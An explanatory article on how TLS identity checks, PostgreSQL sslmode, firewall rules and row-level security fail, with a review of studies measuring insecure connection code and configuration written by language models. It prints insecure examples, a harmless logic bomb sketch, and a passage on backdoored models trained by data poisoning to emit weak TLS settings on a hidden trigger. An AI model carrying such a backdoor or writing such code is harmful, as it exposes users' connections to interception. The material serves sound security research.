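# Hidden logic bombs and weak TLS settings in AI-generated code and configuration

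## How encrypted connections, firewall rules and database access work, and what a logic bomb is

Language models now write much of the code and configuration that opens network connections, filters traffic and sets up databases. This output can contain accidental weaknesses, such as encrypting traffic without checking who is at the other end. It can also contain a logic bomb, which is code that someone deliberately put in a program to stay inactive until a condition is met, such as a certain date, and then do harm. Researchers have documented accidental weaknesses in model-written code extensively, but they know about planted ones mainly from experiments and from code that people wrote.

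Many of the accidental weaknesses involve Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts a network connection and lets the client (the program that opens the connection) check the server's identity. TLS replaced SSL, but much software still uses the old name, so an option called "sslmode" controls TLS. Other weaknesses involve firewalls, which limit who can reach a machine, and the database rules that limit what a user can read after logging in.

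A small example system illustrates all of these. An application runs on machines in the subnet 10.0.1.0/24, the 256 addresses from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255. It stores customers' orders in PostgreSQL, an open-source database, on a server at 10.0.2.10. The server is named db.internal and accepts connections on port 5432.

### The handshake, the certificate and the session keys

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server proves its identity. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, specifies the current version. Leaving out the optional parts, it runs like this:

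1. The client sends a random number, the TLS versions and ciphers it supports, and a key share. In the simplest form of the mathematics, it picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, where *g* and *p* are public.
2. The server chooses a version and a cipher from the client's list, picks its own secret *b*, and sends back *g^b* mod *p*. Each side can now compute *g^(ab)* mod *p*. An eavesdropper who has copied both shares cannot feasibly do so. From here on the two sides encrypt everything they send.
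3. The server sends its certificate, which ties a name to a public key, and a signature over the whole handshake so far. Only the holder of the matching private key can produce that signature.
4. Each side sends a keyed checksum of the handshake messages. If anyone has altered an earlier message, the checksums fail to match and the connection ends.

(In practice, elliptic curves usually replace these powers, but the logic is the same.) Both sides derive session keys from the shared secret and a hash of the handshake messages, with separate keys for each direction. These keys are used for only one connection. The sender then splits its data into records of at most 2^14 bytes and encrypts each one so that decryption fails if the record is changed in transit.

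Step 3 is the weak point, because anyone can make a certificate with any name in it. A certificate is therefore trustworthy only if a chain of signatures supports it. A certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the link between names and keys, signs the server's certificate, often through an intermediate certificate that a root certificate has signed. The client already has a list of root certificates it accepts. Certificate validation means following the signatures up to one of those roots and checking that the certificates are still valid.

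The second check is hostname verification. The IETF, which issues internet standards, describes it as a comparison between the "reference identity", the name the client is trying to connect to, and the "presented identity", the name in the server's certificate. This comparison matters because an attacker can get a genuine certificate for another domain they own, and that certificate will pass validation even though it belongs to the wrong server.

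Both checks happen in the client's software, and the protocol cannot force the client to make them. Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the people who design and build the applications on top of TLS. Libraries therefore tend to make the checks by default and to offer switches that turn them off. In Rust, a programming language, two popular networking libraries have one switch for each check, and GitHub's *Disabled TLS certificate check*, the description of a rule in its code scanner, gives this as the line to look for:

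```
.danger_accept_invalid_certs(true)
```

With that setting, the client accepts any certificate. The companion setting, `danger_accept_invalid_hostnames`, makes it accept any valid certificate, even one issued for a different site. Java similarly separates these steps. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) treats opening the encrypted connection, validating the certificate and verifying the hostname as separate programming tasks. A program can do one of them correctly and omit the others.

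### Intercepting a client that skips validation

Suppose the application connects to db.internal with certificate validation off, and an attacker has gained access to the network. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone on the path between two parties poses as each one to the other. Here the attack would go as follows.

The attacker changes the DNS record that translates db.internal into an address, or takes over the address 10.0.2.10. The application's next connection then goes to the attacker's machine. The application sends its share *g^a*. The attacker picks a secret *m* and answers with *g^m* and a certificate for db.internal. The signature in step 3 is correct, because the attacker made the certificate and holds its private key. A client that validates certificates would stop here, since no authority on its list signed this one. The application doesn't validate certificates, so it continues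 and now shares the secret *g^(am)* with the attacker.

Meanwhile the attacker opens a separate TLS connection to the real database, using another secret *n*, so the two share *g^(bn)*. When the application sends a query, the attacker decrypts it with one set of keys, reads or changes it, re-encrypts it with the other set and passes it on. Results travel back the same way. Both connections use strong, current encryption. Neither end reports an error, and the queries return the expected results.

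Encryption hides data from everyone except the party that completed the key exchange, which in this case is the attacker. Encryption without identity checks still has some value, because someone who only copies packets off the wire learns almost nothing. But Rescorla states that such a connection has "no protection" against an attacker who gets between the two parties, and the standard forbids applications from using TLS this way unless someone has explicitly configured it or a specific application standard provides for it.

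Copying the real server's certificate would not help the attacker. Certificates are public, but only the real server can make the signature, which covers the key shares of that particular handshake.

Programmers call this kind of error API misuse, meaning a call to a security library that compiles and runs but defeats the protection. An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls that a library offers to programs. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reviews 69 studies of API misuse and opens with the example of a client that trusts all hostnames. It attributes these errors to complicated interfaces, poor documentation, insecure sample code and forum answers that people copy. Ordinary testing does little to catch them, because the program behaves the same with the check on or off as long as the real server answers.

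### What an attacker needs for each fault

It is tempting to put every weak TLS setting into one category, and scanners often do. The risks differ a lot.

Without TLS, anyone who can listen to the traffic between the application and the database can read the queries, the results and, depending on the login method, the password. An attacker who can also alter packets can change the data.

A missing identity check takes slightly more work to exploit, because the attacker has to redirect the connection and answer it. That is enough if the client doesn't check the certificate at all, since the attacker doesn't have to break any encryption. If the client validates the certificate chain but not the hostname, the attacker also needs a genuine certificate from an authority the client trusts. The attacker can get one from a public authority by registering a domain and requesting a certificate for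 it, but getting one from a company's private authority may be hard.

Obsolete versions and ciphers rank lower. Rescorla bans SSL 2.0 and 3.0, TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the RC4 cipher and any cipher with a strength below 112 bits, but still accepts TLS 1.2. Permitting TLS 1.0 does not by itself expose a client to attackers. The server must also accept the old version, and the checksums in step 4 are meant to stop an attacker from forcing two modern programs to use it. A client that retries failed connections with an older version weakens that protection. The attacker must then exploit a flaw in the old protocol, which can require unusual access. In the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0, which Google researchers published in 2014, the attacker had to alter traffic and also make the victim's browser send the same secret repeatedly, with about 256 requests for each byte.

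A scan can report both a missing identity check and a permitted old TLS version as "weak TLS". The missing check lets anyone who controls the network path intercept the connection, but the old version usually does not. A count of weak settings therefore means little unless it separates the two.

### The four settings in PostgreSQL

The `sslmode` option in a PostgreSQL connection string takes a one-word value that sets how much the client checks. PostgreSQL's *SSL Support* describes the behaviour for libpq, the project's own client library, which many drivers in other languages build on.

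| sslmode | Encrypts the traffic | Validates the certificate chain | Verifies the server's name | Stops a man in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disable | No | No | No | No |
| require | Yes | No, with one exception | No | No |
| verify-ca | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on who else can get a certificate from the authority |
| verify-full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word "require" is easy to misread. It requires only encryption, so a client using `sslmode=require` behaves exactly like the one in the walkthrough above. Tarjei Husøy wrote a tool called postgres-mitm to demonstrate the attack, as *Postgres SSLMODE Explained* (2018) recounts. The exception in the table applies when a file of root certificates exists on the client machine. libpq then treats `require` as `verify-ca`, for compatibility with old versions. With the same line of configuration, libpq can therefore validate certificates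 on a developer's laptop and skip validation in production. The PostgreSQL documentation discourages relying on this behavior.

Two further modes are weaker: `allow` uses encryption only if the server requires it, and `prefer` only if the server supports it. The default is `prefer`, which PostgreSQL says "makes no sense from a security point of view" and remains only for backward compatibility. Configuring the server to require TLS does not fully fix this, because a client may send a password before the server signals the requirement. The version 19 release notes, published on 19 November (PostgreSQL, 2026), list no change to these modes.

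For the example system, the safe connection string is:

```
postgresql://app@db.internal:5432/shop?sslmode=verify-full&sslrootcert=ca.pem
```

The last part points to a root certificate. Browsers come with a list of roots, but PostgreSQL does not, so somebody has to obtain the file and put it on every client. If the file is missing, `verify-full` fails and `require` works, so a programmer, or a model whose task is to get the connection working, can easily end up with `require`.

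### Firewall rules and their order

TLS protects traffic on its way. Whether a given machine can open a connection to the database in the first place is a matter for the firewall, which compares each new connection with a list of rules. Three lines protect the example server:

```
1  allow  from 10.0.1.0/24  to 10.0.2.10  port 5432
2  deny   from 0.0.0.0/0    to 10.0.2.10  port 5432
3  allow  from 10.0.0.0/16  to 10.0.2.10  any port
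```

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed. With /24 the rule covers 256 addresses, and with /16 it covers 65,536. With /0 no bit is fixed, so 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address. This firewall checks the lines in order, applies the first that matches and drops any traffic that matches none. Line 1 lets the application reach the database. Line 2 blocks any other machine that tries port 5432. Line 3 lets the rest of the internal network reach the server's other ports for monitoring and maintenance.

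If lines 2 and 3 are swapped, a laptop at 10.0.9.7 that tries port 5432 matches the broad "allow" before the "deny", so the database is open to the whole internal network. All three rules are still there, each looks reasonable by itself, and nothing stops working. Swapping lines 1 and 2 instead would cut the application off from its database, and someone would notice within minutes. Errors that open access can last for years because they don't cause failures that users would report.

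The result also depends on the product. Some firewalls apply the last matching rule instead of the first, and on those the list in its original order already exposes the database to 10.0.9.7. Some cloud services have only unordered "allow" rules, so one broad rule cancels the effect of every narrow one.

The cruder mistake is to write 0.0.0.0/0 as the source in line 1. People do this largely because it makes a connection problem go away at once, whatever the cause. The severity depends on how the server is connected. Addresses that begin with 10 are private, and the internet does not route to them, so the rule in the example would admit every machine that has a route to the server, including those on the internal network, partner networks and the company's VPN. If the server also has a public address under the same rule, or a router forwards internet traffic to it, the rule admits machines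 from anywhere on the internet. Specialists call this a security smell, a recurring configuration pattern that suggests a weakness without proving one. They look for such smells mainly in infrastructure as code, the files that a tool uses to build servers, networks, firewalls and databases.

The similar string 0.0.0.0 means something else in PostgreSQL's own configuration. The `listen_addresses` setting determines on which of its own network addresses the server accepts connections. *Connections and Authentication*, from begriffs open source's copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that 0.0.0.0 in this setting stands for all of the machine's IPv4 addresses. A sound firewall still prevents outsiders from reaching a server with this setting.

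Someone who reaches port 5432 still needs a valid login, unless the database doesn't require one. If a firewall restricts access to the port, a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. For that reason, *Postgres SSLMODE Explained* ranks limiting inbound traffic as the best protection for a database, ahead of any `sslmode`. Where that is not feasible, it recommends always using `verify-full`.

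### Row-level security

After login, ordinary database permissions work by table: a user who may read the orders table may read every order in it. Row-level security is finer. It consists of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. One table and one policy show how it works:

```
CREATE TABLE orders (customer text, item text, price numeric);
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
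CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders USING (customer = current_user);
```

Suppose a table holds two orders from alice and one from bob, and both users have permission to use it. When alice asks for all orders, the database evaluates `customer = current_user` for each row and returns only her two. It does this before applying the conditions in her own query, so she can't bypass the check by changing those conditions. The database applies the same expression to writes, so it refuses if alice tries to insert an order in bob's name.

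PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* also describes several ways a table can have a policy and still be unprotected. Row-level security is off by default, so without the second line above, the database stores the policy but ignores it, and alice sees bob's order. Enabling row-level security without a policy is a mistake somebody soon notices, because only the owner and a few privileged accounts can see any rows. Several policies on one table normally combine with OR, so adding a second one with the condition `true` shows every row to everyone, however strict the first is. Superusers and, normally, the table's owner bypass the policies altogether, so an application that logs in under the account that created the tables, a common shortcut, gets every row.

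In the example system, the application sits between customers and the database and can filter the rows itself, so row-level security is a second barrier. Some hosted services let a web page query the database directly, and in that case row-level security may be the only barrier.

### Logic bombs

Nobody has to intend any harm for the faults above to occur. A logic bomb requires intent by definition. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the harm it then does, and somebody put both there on purpose. This harmless version prints a line where a real one would do damage:

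```
function nightly_report(today):
    print(total_sales(today))
    if today >= 1 March 2030:               # trigger
        print("a payload would run here")   # payload
```

Every test run before March 2030 passes, and the nightly report is correct until then. The trigger could also be the ten-thousandth run, the name of a particular machine, or one employee's removal from the payroll. A logic bomb can also do harm without deleting anything. For example, a function that connects with `verify-full` until a certain day and with `require` afterwards would be a logic bomb if someone wrote it that way to let an attacker in.

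That "if" matters a lot, because the code does not show intent. Trial software that stops working after thirty days has the same structure as a logic bomb, but its seller advertises the time limit. Accidental bugs can also lie dormant. The PostgreSQL documentation gives an example in which a policy looks up each user's clearance in a second table. An administrator, alice, lowers mallory's clearance and then writes something secret into a row that mallory used to be able to read. If mallory's own query is waiting for that row at that moment, the database can return the new text while still applying the old clearance. The leak is harmful and occurs only under a rare condition, but it is a bug rather than a logic bomb because nobody planned it.

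A backdoor is a hidden way into a program, such as a password that the programmer wrote into the code. Someone who knows of it has to choose to use it, whereas a logic bomb can go off without anyone acting at the time. The two can overlap, for instance when a secret message from outside triggers the bomb.

A backdoored model is a language model that someone has trained to behave normally except when a trigger, such as a phrase in the request, appears in its input. One way to produce such a model is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data to change what the model later produces. The trigger is then stored in the model's learned parameters, the numbers that determine its output, rather than as a hidden branch in source code that a reviewer could read.

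A trigger in a model is easy to confuse with a trigger in the code it generates. Suppose a model writes `sslmode=verify-full` for most customers but `sslmode=require` whenever the request mentions one particular company. The model has a trigger, but the code it writes does not. The connection is open to interception from the first run, whatever the date, and anyone who knows the setting can spot it. Now suppose an angry employee asks an ordinary model for the report function above, including the date check. The trigger is then only in the code, so testing the model for hidden phrases would not find it. Both kinds of trigger can also occur together. A phrase in a request could cause a backdoored model to write a date check that activates months later on a machine where the model has never run.

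If an unmodified model writes `require` because many examples in its training data did, the fault is accidental, even if it would help an attacker. In experiments with deliberately corrupted models, the intent is known because the researchers chose it. Code found outside such experiments has no record of intent, so a suspicious condition in it is a reason to ask who added it and why.

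## Tests of model-written code that opens encrypted connections

To find out how often ordinary, uncorrupted models write insecure connection code, researchers send a model the same request many times and inspect every program that comes back. Mousavi and colleagues did this for Java's security libraries in September 2023. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 sixteen tasks, each in three wordings, and collected 30 answers per wording. About 70% of the programs that used the intended library misused it, and on the TLS tasks the rate was 85%. Some of the hostname checks looked like this:

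```
public boolean verify(String hostname, SSLSession session) {
    return true;
}
```

Java calls this function to decide whether to accept a server's name, and the function accepts all of them.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In May 2026, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *R+R*, repeated twelve of the sixteen tasks with two newer models. GPT-5.5 topped a public ranking of coding models at the time. Llama-3.3-70B is an open-weight model, which a company can download and run on its own machines. The tasks and scoring rules stayed the same, so the results show fairly directly how two and a half years of progress affected model-written TLS code.

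### How the test counts a fault

Nine of the twelve tasks concern cryptography, such as encrypting a string or storing a key. The other three concern TLS: opening an encrypted socket (a two-way connection between programs), verifying the hostname and validating the certificate. Each model writes 1,080 programs under each condition, with three wordings per task and 30 programs per wording. The baseline request gives the task without security advice and asks for a complete program that compiles with Java 8, in a single class with a main function to test it.

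Ten further conditions add something to that request. One adds a short security instruction, five add reference material from a mixed collection, and four add reference material of only one kind. Eleven conditions and two models make 23,760 programs. (The team also ran some stress tests and a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, outside that count.)

A program is valid if it compiles and uses the part of the Java library that the task is meant to exercise. The researchers first repaired trivial compile errors such as missing imports. They then searched each valid program for thirteen known types of misuse, using a static analysis tool called CryptoGuard followed by manual review. For GPT-5.5's baseline the arithmetic is:

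```
attempts                                1,080
valid programs                          1,019   (94.4% of attempts)
valid, with at least one misuse           373   (36.6% of valid programs)
valid, with no detected misuse            646   (59.8% of attempts)
```

The 36.6% is the misuse rate that Lu and colleagues report. The last line is the joint yield, the share of attempts that produced a program that was both valid and free of misuse. It helps to keep the two separate, because a model can lower its misuse rate simply by producing fewer valid programs. In the same experiment, one method of finding reference material led to the lowest misuse rate in its group but also the fewest valid programs.

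Llama's baseline was worse on both measures. It misused the library in 58.5% of its valid programs, and its joint yield was 37%.

### Results on the three TLS tasks

The overall rates understate the problem for TLS. This table adds up Lu and colleagues' counts across wordings. Each entry is the number of faulty programs out of the valid ones. The GPT-4 counts are the older ones, from 2023.

| Task | GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
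|---|---|---|---|
| Open a TLS socket | 76 of 76 | 90 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Verify the hostname | 23 of 45 | 43 of 43 | 38 of 62 |
| Validate the certificate | 27 of 27 | 67 of 67 | 19 of 58 |
| All three TLS tasks | 126 of 148 (85%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 127 of 210 (60%) |
| The nine cryptography tasks | 454 of 732 (62%) | 369 of 773 (48%) | 246 of 809 (30%) |

Llama wrote no clean TLS programs in 270 attempts. GPT-5.5 wrote 83 in 270 attempts (31%), compared with 70% on the cryptography tasks. The TLS tasks account for 60 of GPT-5.5's 61 invalid programs.

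GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4 on certificate validation, somewhat better on sockets, and hardly better on hostname verification. Its misuse rate on hostname verification was higher (61% against 51%), but it also wrote more valid programs, so the number without misuse rose from 22 to 24 out of 90 attempts.

How bad these faults are depends on which check is missing. All 70 of GPT-5.5's faulty socket programs lacked the hostname check. Java makes this an easy mistake, because its basic TLS socket validates the certificate chain by default but compares names only if the program switches the comparison on:

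```
SSLParameters p = socket.getSSLParameters();
p.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(p);
```

Without these lines, the connection still opens, but an attacker on the network path can intercept it using a genuine certificate for some other domain. Llama's programs were often worse. On the hostname task, all 43 of its valid programs also had broken certificate validation, so an attacker could use a homemade certificate. None of GPT-5.5's hostname programs had this second flaw, a difference that a single "misuse rate" does not show.

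Some of the faults counted have nothing to do with TLS. In one wording of the certificate task, 12 of GPT-5.5's 26 valid programs were faulty, and ten of those contained a password written into the source code. That is a weakness, but it doesn't let anyone intercept the connection.

### Why the rates might be different in practice

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the results. All 30 of GPT-5.5's programs were faulty when the prompt asked for two functions that encrypt and decrypt a string, but none of the 60 were when it asked for a symmetric algorithm for encryption or for decryption. In the hashing task, one wording produced 28 faulty programs out of 30, and the other two produced none out of 60. The TLS socket task varied less, with 28, 21 and 21 faulty programs out of 30 for the three wordings. Thirty answers to one wording therefore can't be treated as thirty independent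 requests, and a different choice of three wordings could have shifted the averages considerably. Mousavi and colleagues had tried synonyms on GPT-4 and seen little change, so this sensitivity may depend on the model. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, found that the style of prompt also changed how often programs compiled.

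The definition of validity probably makes the TLS results look worse than they would be in everyday use. Java's higher-level class for web connections, HttpsURLConnection, checks both the certificate chain and the hostname without extra code. A program that relies on it for the socket or hostname task is safe, but the test marks it invalid because it avoids the lower-level interface that the task targets. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did this in some runs. The hostname task expects a custom verifier, but with HttpsURLConnection, Java calls a custom verifier only after its own hostname comparison has failed, so the verifier can only make the check looser. The test therefore measures how models do when they write the identity checks themselves, and the risk is lower for a developer who just wants to download a web page over HTTPS.

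Other features of the experiment could raise or lower the numbers. The models had one attempt and could not run their code, search for documentation or revise. Coding agents do all of these, although an ordinary test run would not reveal a missing hostname check. Lu and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the intermediate text that a model can write before it answers. They required Java 8, released in 2014, so that CryptoGuard could read the compiled code. The final labels depend partly on human judgment because manual review supplements CryptoGuard. In an earlier benchmark that Mousavi and colleagues cite, CryptoGuard alone found only 49% of known misuses.

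### A security instruction compared with reference material

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. The experiment's three-sentence security instruction tells the model to act as a senior engineer, write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms, but it does not mention certificates or hostnames.

Retrieval takes more work. Lu and colleagues assembled 2,949 passages from Java's documentation, its security guide, 20 secure code examples and 13 short descriptions of misuse. For each request, a search program picked the five passages closest in meaning and pasted them into the prompt. The misuse rates below are for all twelve tasks, with one of the search methods:

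| Condition | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 27.8% | about 14% |
| Retrieved passages, with an order to ignore them | 38.4% | 18.5% |

Telling the models to write secure code halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate but barely affected Llama's. Code examples lowered Llama's rate more than any other single kind of material, and the rate fell further, to 21.5%, when a person chose the passages for each task by hand. A company that runs a model like Llama on its own machines would therefore gain much more from giving it a few correct examples than from telling it to write secure code.

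Oddly, the last row of the table shows that both models still did much better than with the plain request when they were given the passages but explicitly told not to use them. Lu and colleagues stress that misuse rose when the models were told to disregard the passages, and they conclude that the models do use them. But GPT-5.5's 18.5% is almost the same as its result with the security instruction. For the stronger model, perhaps much of the benefit of retrieval comes from the hint that security matters, and less from the information in the passages. The experiment can't settle this, since a model may also fail to ignore text that it has read. A control with five irrelevant passages would help.

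Competing demands can undo part of the gain. The team added two sentences saying the program would run on a constrained device and should use little memory and computation. With retrieval still on, GPT-5.5's misuse rate rose by 3.8 percentage points, while Llama's fell by 2.1.

The most striking result came from the thirteen descriptions of misuse alone. With five of them in each prompt, GPT-5.5 produced no detected misuse in any valid program, and only about 6% of its programs were invalid. This result is partly circular because the descriptions come from the thirteen misuse types that Mousavi and colleagues catalogued, and the scoring checks for the same types. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 would avoid a kind of mistake that nobody had described to it.

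It isn't wholly circular, though, because the model still had to turn a written prohibition into working Java. GPT-5.5 can evidently write a proper hostname check but usually doesn't unless the prompt mentions it. The ways of breaking TLS authentication are few and well known, so a team could list them in its coding assistant's standing instructions. The full collection did worse than the thirteen descriptions alone. Its search preferred code examples and passages from the security guide, so the descriptions rarely reached the model.

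### What Veracode's pass rates leave out

The reports of Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, are quoted much more widely than any of this. Veracode (2026) announced in October that models had passed 62% of its security tests on average, up from 56% in July, and called this the first meaningful gain since the series began in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Several newer models now score higher than GPT-5.5, which led the July ranking with 68%.

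Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025) describes the original method. Veracode wrote 80 code-completion tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution, and gave the models no guidance on security. The 62% is close to the 63% of GPT-5.5's valid programs that had no detected misuse in Lu and colleagues' test, but this is a coincidence.

Veracode's October test covers four classes of weakness. Two are injection flaws, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database query or a log file. The third is cross-site scripting, in which the input becomes code in someone else's browser. The fourth is the use of broken or risky cryptographic algorithms, which models passed 87% of the time. None of the four covers certificate validation or hostname verification, so a client that uses the newest cipher but accepts any certificate would still pass the fourth. The 87% pass rate therefore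 doesn't show that models now handle encrypted connections well.

The six-point rise in the headline pass rate may partly reflect which models Veracode chose to test, since the July ranking had eleven models and the October one eighteen. Veracode says most of the gain came from cross-site scripting, where the pass rate is still only 18%. The pass rates for the four classes average about 50%, and the figures by programming language also average well below the headline 62%. The 62% matches the mean of the eighteen ranked models, so the breakdowns seem to be based on a different set, perhaps one that includes older models. Veracode also has a commercial interest in how people read the numbers. Its announcement recommends a mid-priced model together with Veracode's scanner over an expensive model alone. That is a reason to be careful with the advice, though it doesn't make the test results wrong.

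Models passed only 31% of Veracode's tests in Java, against 57% to 64% in the other three languages. Both of the Java studies may therefore overstate the problem for TLS code in languages such as Python, whose popular web libraries make both identity checks by default. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) reported that reasoning models passed 56% of tests and other models 51%. If the difference is similar for TLS code, switching reasoning off made GPT-5.5 look worse than it is, but a five-point gap would account for only a small part of its 60% misuse rate.

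### Steering a model from the inside

In October 2026, much of the same Auckland group tried changing what happens inside the model while it writes, rather than changing its input with instructions or retrieved passages. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) calls this method CrypSteer.

One study starts with 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. Both programs in a pair do the same job but differ in one decision, such as whether they use the sound hash function SHA-256 or the broken SHA-1. The researchers feed both programs to a model and record its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, at one layer near the middle. They average these over each program and subtract the insecure program's average from the secure one's. The difference, called a "repair vector", represents how the model's internal state changes when someone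 fixes the fault.

Different repairs give quite different vectors, and some are up to 22 times as long as others. The team scales them all to the same length, so that no kind of repair dominates, and looks for a single direction *v* that fits as many kinds of repair as possible. While the model generates new code, they add a multiple of this direction to the activation *h* at each step:

*h′ = h + ασv*

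Here *σ* measures how widely the model's activations vary between programs, and *α* sets the strength. The model's weights and the user's request stay the same.

With *α* = 1, the share of programs that made the secure choice rose in all five models tested, by between 5.3 and 15.0 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most, rising from 62.1% to 77.1%. Usually, a few more programs were also broken. The share of programs that were both secure and structurally sound rose by less, between 2.3 and 9.7 points, and doubling the strength lowered this share in four of the five models. Subtracting the direction made the code less secure, which is good evidence that the direction has a causal effect on these choices. The team notes that someone could subtract it on purpose to produce insecure code.

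CrypSteer covers ten of the thirteen categories in the catalogue that Mousavi and colleagues compiled. The three it leaves out are the TLS ones: improper sockets, improper hostname verification and improper certificate validation. The method may carry over to these, because when the researchers left a category out while computing the steering direction and then tested on that category, security still improved in every model, by 3.9 to 13.2 points. But the ten repairs mostly swap one value or function for another, such as SHA-256 for SHA-1 or a random key for a fixed one, while adding a missing hostname check takes extra lines. The models were also small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and none was in the class of GPT-5.5. It is still unknown whether steering would make any model verify hostnames more often.

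### Why models produce these faults

The usual explanation, that models learned from insecure code, is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is only correlational. Mousavi and colleagues report that all twenty types of misuse they found in GPT-4's programs are common in software written by people. They also note that GPT-4 misused Java's cryptography library in 62% of programs, while an earlier survey of Java projects on GitHub found misuse in 64% of cases. The similarity is suggestive but weak evidence, because the first figure counts whole programs, the second counts individual uses of the library, and the tasks were not a sample of what GitHub projects do. A proper test would require training two otherwise identical models, one on data without the insecure examples, and comparing their output. None of these studies did that.

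If training data is to blame for these mistakes, it has shaped what the models write by default more than what they are able to write. Mousavi and colleagues found that GPT-4 used an obsolete hash function in its code while recommending a sound one in the accompanying text. GPT-5.5 stopped making the thirteen catalogued mistakes once it had descriptions of them.

A second explanation is that people don't ask for the checks, so they get a program that connects to a server without them. Researchers have partly tested this, since it is easy to vary the request and keep everything else fixed. Lu and colleagues tested it by including a security instruction, and the result depended on the model.

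*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how the wording of a prompt affects the security of the code a model writes. It uses 150 Python tasks in three versions that differ only in their security guidance. The insecure version might ask the model to disable certificate validation for compatibility, the neutral one asks for production-ready code, and the secure one specifies the right practice, including, where it applies, that the program must validate certificates and verify hostnames. Across seven models, the secure versions reduced some of the targeted faults but did not reliably eliminate vulnerabilities. Another language model scored the code and agreed with experts about 86% of the time. The overall result combines certificate checks with many other kinds of cryptographic fault.

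The lack of an explicit request for a security check can't explain all the failures in the TLS tasks. It fits well with the socket task, where the request mentions only "secure communication" and GPT-5.5 left out the hostname check in 70 of 90 programs. But the hostname task asks for hostname verification by name, and 38 of 62 valid programs still got it wrong.

The third explanation is that the code runs with or without certificate checks. Lu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write the smallest program that runs, which for TLS means one that opens a connection and passes some data back and forth. Skipping the checks can even help in a demonstration, because a self-contained program may have to connect to a test server with a self-signed certificate, which a correct client would reject. The hard-coded passwords in GPT-5.5's code fit this account. They appeared in all 60 programs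 it wrote for the two tasks about storing a key and an access token, as expected when a program must run without a user to supply a password.

No experiment here has directly tested whether the missing checks are a habit of the model or a reasonable response to being asked for a demo. The baseline prompt asks for a complete program with a main function to test it, which comes close to asking for a demo, and every other condition kept that request. Dropping it, or asking for a component of an existing production system instead, would distinguish the two explanations.

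## Tests of model-written firewall, server and database configuration

A program that checks certificates correctly can still rely on a database that accepts connections from the whole internet. That depends on configuration, which models now write too, often as infrastructure as code. In Terraform, a popular tool for such files, a few lines are enough to open the example database's port to everyone:

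```
resource "aws_security_group" "db" {
  ingress {
    from_port   = 5432
    to_port     = 5432
    protocol    = "tcp"
    cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
  }
}
```

The block declares one resource, a firewall on Amazon's cloud, AWS. In Terraform, a resource is something the tool creates and manages, such as a server, a network or a storage bucket. A scanner would flag the address range and might also flag the missing description, which is untidy but doesn't give anyone access. Most research on model-written configuration counts findings like these, and often gives both kinds the same weight.

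### Model-written files compared with human ones

A count of scanner findings in model-written files means little by itself, because configuration written by people also has plenty of faults. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore ran the same scanners on model-written and human-written files. The benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 requests in plain English, of which sixty ask for a single service, such as a storage bucket, and forty for a larger system of several connected parts. Nine models answered them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two ran in more than one reasoning mode, so there were twelve model setups in total. Four of the 1,200 attempts failed, leaving 1,196 files. The standing instructions asked for production-ready code and didn't mention security.

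For comparison, Shaw took 634 human-written templates from three public repositories. Three scanners from different companies, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, checked every file on both sides. The main measure is vulnerability density:

*density = findings from all three scanners ÷ resources declared in the file*

If each scanner reported both the open address range and the missing description, the block above would have a density of six.

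Larger files have far fewer findings per resource. Among the human templates, density falls from 4.51 in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with twenty or more. A comparison that ignores file size can therefore make the same model look either much worse or safer than people. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 12.12 findings per resource on the simple requests, 4.6 times the human average of 2.66, but 4.38 on the complex ones, 1.6 times the human average. Its median on the complex requests was 0.68, below the human median of 1.00. Its density was lower on the complex requests because those files were much bigger. The models declared about 50 resources per file for these requests, while the human templates average about five.

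Shaw therefore compares files only with others of similar size:

| Resources in the file | Model density as a multiple of human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

Averaged across file sizes, the twelve configurations have 3.21 to 3.87 times the human density, and 3.5 times when pooled. Shaw concludes from this narrow range that switching to another leading model would hardly help. The gap is widest for the smallest files, which reviewers are likely to skim because something like a five-line storage bucket looks obviously correct.

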